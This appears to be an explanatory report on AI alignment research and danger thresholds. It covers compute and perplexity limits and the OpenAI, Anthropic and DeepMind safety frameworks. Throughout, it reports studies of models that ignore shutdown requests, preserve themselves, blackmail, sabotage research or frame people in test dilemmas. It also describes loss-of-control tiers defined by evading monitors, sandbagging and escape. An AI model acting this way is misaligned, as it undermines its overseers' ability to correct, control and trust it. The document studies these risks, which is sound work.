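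Other results point the opposite way. In *ShutdownMod*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, among the most capable models of mid-2026, hardly ever ignored a request that they could check, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model, did so most often. In *SurvAIval*, Google's models had both the lowest rate of self-preservation (Gemini 4 Argon, at 4 per cent) and the highest (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Petrova and Burden found that models from the same developer tended to rank close together for conduct, but knowing the developer evidently isn't enough to predict how a model will behave.

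Release date predicts whether a model will continue misaligned actions better than size does. In the test, GPT-5.2 avoided continuing them about 94 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* attributes Haiku 4.5's lead over the larger Sonnet 4.5 to more recent safety training. That is plausible, but release date can't prove it, because newer models have newer safety training and are usually more capable too. Separating the two causes would require changing a model's safety training while keeping everything else the same.

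### Training one model to behave differently

Kutasov and colleagues, working at Anthropic, did this mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in three fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model further in different ways.

| Additional training | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
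| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas, with a tenth as much text as the 3% version | About 1% |

The rate fell by a factor of about twenty. No ladder of intelligence could have predicted this, because every copy began with the same abilities. Ten thousand examples of correct behaviour barely helped, but explanations of why it was correct helped a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), the rate went back up to 19 per cent.

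The model trained on giving advice also did best in separate audits of its behaviour, although giving advice looks nothing like the test, since the person has the dilemma and the AI only talks. Models trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test scored well on it but did not improve in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Similarly, a dog trained in only one room can fail to obey elsewhere.

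The effects of training on stories and documents about well-behaved AI also carried over. In one experiment this training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and in others the benefit survived later training by reward. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude 4 had misbehaved because its safety training consisted mostly of chats, so when given tools and a dramatic plot it fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing a name doesn't change what a model can do, so Sonnet 4's good conduct seems to have depended partly on which character it was playing.

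Training can make behaviour worse with equally little effect on ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports on eight openly available models that researchers trained on narrow sets of bad examples. Misconduct rose in most of them, by different amounts for different behaviours, while six of the eight lost no more than 1.7 percentage points of capability. Qwen 3.8 27B hardly changed, possibly because the light training method had little effect on it. It was also the model that most often ignored requests to stop, so resistance to bad training and willingness to stop are probably separate.

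Researchers still disagree about how far training in good behaviour generalises. Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced each fault while largely preserving capability. The improvement also held on a test the agents had not trained for, in long audit conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

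Both can be right, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests already measure and checked for the same faults elsewhere, which is easier than making a model trustworthy in situations nobody has thought of. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule out such situations and that their methods may work less well on more capable models. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who check that reasoning for signs of trouble will therefore have less of it to read, so greater capability could make disobedience harder to detect even where it doesn't make disobedience more common.

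## Danger thresholds with one measure or several

A danger threshold for AI specifies something to measure, a level that triggers action, and the action to take. For example, a developer could test how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon, and add safeguards before release if the help exceeds a set level.

Planning, goal formation and disobedience don't reliably rise together, so developers can't assume that the easiest one to measure will cover every danger. People who write thresholds therefore have to choose among one general measure, a separate measure for each dangerous ability, and a condition that combines several factors.

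### Training compute

The easiest general measure to obtain is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model could cause severe, widespread harm if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's original timetable let the Commission start fining these developers in August 2026. California's law on frontier AI uses a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations.

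A developer can estimate compute before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of pieces of training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European line. With 120 billion parameters and the same amount of text, it needs 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the line. This calculation doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is, and an inspector can check it against records of chip use.

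Compute has much the same weakness as brain volume, which predicted how birds compared with one another on the cylinder task but not how they compared with apes. It is a fair guide for comparing models built by similar methods, but a poor one when the methods differ. Developers also keep learning to get more from the same compute, so 10²⁵ operations produce a more capable model each year. To account for this, the Act lets the Commission change the threshold or add a smaller model because of its test results or number of users. It also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous.

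Under the European rules, compute mainly determines which models need close assessment, and what happens next depends on particular risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the European and Californian rules, assesses cyber attacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately. Anthropic also once used compute to decide when to test. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from October 2024 it reassessed its models after a fourfold rise in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of other improvements. Because compute is a crude measure, it is safer to use it to decide when to test a model than to decide whether the model is dangerous. If the threshold is low enough, most errors only lead to unnecessary testing.

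### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different general measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

where *N* is the number of pieces in the text and *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right piece rose from 37 to about 45 per cent.

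Pachocki wants developers to promise not to pass an agreed score until they can understand and monitor their models better. He did not name a first limit, but he expects major new capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he adds that he doesn't know what these capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. This is the best argument for a general measure, because it can justify caution about dangers that nobody has thought to test for separately.

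A general measure such as perplexity also predicts little about which capabilities a system will have. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. People at least think they know which abilities come with each rung of the animal ladder, but they have matched capabilities to perplexity scores only after AI systems reached those scores.

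Perplexity also measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later training and from reasoning. The proposed measure therefore barely reflected an enormous improvement in planning during those years, when reasoning models began to solve the disguised planning puzzles that had defeated ordinary language models.

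Ivanov measured the problem for openly available reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open models' scores (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). A limit on perplexity would therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit led developers to put all their effort into later training.

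Comparing laboratories is harder still, because they cut text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total −ln *p* of 12. If the first cuts the sentence into 12 pieces and the second into 16, they score 1.0 and 0.75 per piece. A limit of 0.8 would stop only the second developer. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models use many more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the scores would still depend on the choice of text.

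Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit. A colleague preferred perplexity to compute as a measure, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently, and perplexity can reflect those gains. Both comments appear in Don't Worry About the Vase, which supports publishing the scores and complains that Anthropic prefers capability tests but has named no specific alternative.

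A week later, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the company wants safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such a limit would be hard to set on one scale, because models are already far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others.

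### Dangerous systems below the trigger

Suppose a regulator uses a general index of capability but is worried about one ability, such as breaking into computer networks. The index and the ability correlate at 0.8 across systems, and both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The regulator requires safeguards when a system reaches 1 on the index, and the ability becomes dangerous above 1.

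A system that scores 0.5 on the index, well below the trigger, has an expected level of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on the dangerous ability. Systems with this index score vary around 0.4 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. To be dangerous, the system has to be at least 0.6, or one standard deviation, above its expected level. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance is about 16 per cent.

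| Correlation | Expected ability at 0.5 on the index | Spread | Chance that this system is dangerous | Share of all dangerous systems below the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 16% | 38% |
| 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 12% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 5% | 19% |

The middle row is roughly what Zhu's data imply for predicting one benchmark from the average of the others. The last column shows how many dangerous systems the trigger misses altogether. Even at a correlation of 0.95, which is very high for two different tests, nearly one dangerous system in five gets no safeguards.

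The regulator could lower the trigger. At a correlation of 0.8, the regulator would have to move the trigger from 1 to about 0, the average, to reduce the chance of danger at the trigger to 5 per cent. Half of all systems would then need safeguards, up from 16 per cent, and most of that half would not have the dangerous ability.

Real systems may not follow a normal distribution. A developer that trains a model specifically for security work can push its security ability much further from the expected level than a normal distribution would suggest. A threshold also matters most for the newest systems, which lie beyond the range of the models used to estimate the correlation.

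Measuring the dangerous ability directly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If scores on a hacking test correlate at 0.95 with what models could do in a real attack, the last row of the table applies to that test too.

### A separate threshold for each ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that could open new routes is "Critical" and also needs safeguards during development. When OpenAI introduced this version, it listed long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance, self-replication and undermining safeguards for further research, so the abilities closest to independent planning and disobedience had no thresholds of their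 own.

In August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached Critical, the company's top level, for ability in cyber attacks (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under this standard, a developer acts when it can't show that a model is below the threshold, without waiting for proof that the model is above it. The standard makes sense because, according to OpenAI's governance framework, a single round of testing shows the least that a model can do, and better tools or prompts may bring out more.

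Less than two weeks later, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should write a structured safety argument before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on a frontier model. This rule would apply regardless of the model's scores on tests of weapons or hacking.

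Anthropic's 2023 policy was much more like a ladder. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause if it reached a level without the required safeguards. Anthropic then moved away from this structure. In 2024, it stopped using the levels to classify models and used them only for sets of safeguards. In 2025, it dropped a commitment to define each level's tests in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In February 2026, it stopped listing the controls that future levels would need and instead asked for a strong argument that each danger is under control.

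In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic also separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasoned that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but the separation leaves outsiders with a weaker promise to hold the company to. It is also harder to check whether a company has made a strong argument than whether it has put a list of controls in place, and Anthropic accepts that people may disagree about which arguments are strong.

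The July 2026 version has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research probably helped to double the rate of progress in overall capability. If a usual year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase in a year (9 × 9). Anthropic therefore uses a general measure, progress in overall capability, inside one of its specific thresholds. It revised the definition of this threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it has been difficult to define.

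An earlier version of the threshold was no easier to apply. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The company had therefore fallen back on a general comparison between models, committing to write a sabotage risk report for every leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Google DeepMind also sets separate thresholds, called "critical capability levels", for weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and AI research in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It treats the risk of a model undermining human control separately.

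Separate tests catch the uneven systems that an index misses, but they are slow and expensive, often need outside experts, and can't cover abilities that nobody thought to test. A general measure can partly make up for these limits. A sudden fall in perplexity, or a sudden rise on a capability index, would be a good reason to look for new dangers, even if the existing tests found none. Both methods could still miss a system with a modest general score and an unexpected dangerous skill.

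### Joint conditions and the misuse counterexample

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems has four conditions. People must rely heavily on the system, it must have extensive access to sensitive assets, and it must have at least a moderate capacity both for pursuing goals on its own and for subterfuge. Together, these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Reliance and access depend on how people use the system, so Anthropic could bring it back below the threshold by removing its access, without changing its intelligence.

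A model's propensities matter only once the trigger has been met, when Anthropic recommends that developers argue that their systems won't commit sabotage. Evidence that a model has no tendency to deceive can support this argument, along with monitoring and checks on its code. That order seems right, because a model's conduct can vary greatly between settings and may improve when there are signs of a test. If a developer waited for proof of bad conduct, the first proof might be a real act of sabotage.

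OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers also combine abilities. A model reaches the second tier if it handles long, complex projects about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. It reaches the third if it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and hides so well that monitoring can't rule out an escape from control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of AI self-improvement.

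A danger threshold that requires several criteria to be met at once produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous systems. Suppose the threshold requires two dangerous abilities and two risky conditions of use, and an assessor has a 90 per cent chance of noticing each one when it is present. If the errors are independent, the chance of noticing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so the assessor would miss about a third of the systems that meet the threshold. There would be fewer misses if the errors tended to happen together, but each criterion would still need a lower bar than it would as a separate threshold.

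An AI system that took control from people on its own initiative would probably need to plan, have a goal nobody meant to give it, and disobey, but many other dangers do not require all three.

| Danger | Planning | A goal of its own | Disobeying the person in charge of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a novice to make a known weapon | Little | No | No |
| Breaking into a protected network for a criminal | Yes, including subgoals | No | No |
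| Deleting a hospital's records by mistake | No | No | No |
| Secretly sabotaging the training of its successor | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The first two rows cover misuse, where part of the danger is that the system obeys its user. Anthropic's first weapons threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with only basic technical training. The person supplies the goal and much of the planning, and the system only has to answer questions well. OpenAI's highest tier for cyber attacks includes a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target "given only a high-level desired goal". Such a model plans its own subgoals to reach a final goal that someone else has chosen.

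A safe system has to refuse such orders, as a guide dog refuses to walk into traffic. A single score for disobedience would be misleading, because refusing a criminal's orders lowers one risk while refusing to shut down raises another. A rule that counted a system as dangerous only if it combined planning, goal formation and disobedience would miss every row of the table except the last. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem by treating each kind of danger as sufficient by itself, and use joint conditions only for loss of control.

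### Test design from animal research

Psychologists who test animals have long had to work out what a low score means. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, list three things to establish before interpreting one: that the animal can perceive the test, that it can handle the apparatus, and that it wants to take part. An AI agent may also fail a hacking test because it can't read a tool's output or because it refuses the task.

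Refusals can also make abilities look more closely related than they are. Bold chimpanzees and orangutans did better than shy ones on a set of physical problems, and Schubiger and colleagues warn that the influence of a trait like boldness can create correlations between tests. Similarly, a model trained to refuse risky requests will score low on tests of both weapons and hacking, which could be mistaken for a low general ability to do harm. Developers can check by testing a version of the model without this training.

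Evaluators of AI could copy a simple control from one memory experiment on marmosets. The researchers gave the animals a very easy version of the task before and after the hard ones. The marmosets did worse the second time, so loss of interest, and not just memory, had probably affected their scores. Easy questions at the start and end of a long test could show whether an AI agent had lost track of the task, but they wouldn't expose a model that answered the easy questions properly and failed the hard ones on purpose.

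Animal researchers also try to rule out simpler explanations, as in the proposal to remove the apparatus after the crow has seen it. An evaluator could do the same in a hacking test by changing the network so that a published attack no longer works. A model that had memorised the attack would repeat it, while one that could plan would look for another way in. Using new problems matters even more for AI than for animals, because a language model may have read about the test.

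Some researchers describe each species by a profile instead of ranking them all on one scale. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) rate species' conscious experience separately on five dimensions, including how rich their perceptions are and how far their experience connects past and future. Elephants, for example, probably have a richer experience of smell than humans and a less detailed one of sight. Under their rule for combining scores, a species that leads on every component of a dimension leads on that dimension, but if the components correlate poorly, researchers may do better to compare them separately. Although consciousness is a different subject from dangerous abilities, the same rule would suit a regulator deciding which AI tests to merge into an index.

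The Animal-AI Environment tests AI systems on problems taken from animal experiments, in a simulated arena with food, walls, ramps and transparent barriers. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues reported in 2022 that 52 children aged six to ten and 30 AI agents did about equally well at simple navigation. The children were much better at going round obstacles and keeping track of hidden objects, and both groups did badly with tools. In 2024, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues put language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, into the arena without extra training. The models completed some of the tasks, but children did better.

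Both experiments predate the models of 2026, so they don't show how current systems would score. A new result would help judge whether a household robot could fetch a ball from behind a sofa, but it would be a poor basis for deciding when to apply safeguards against hacking, which needs no physical skill.
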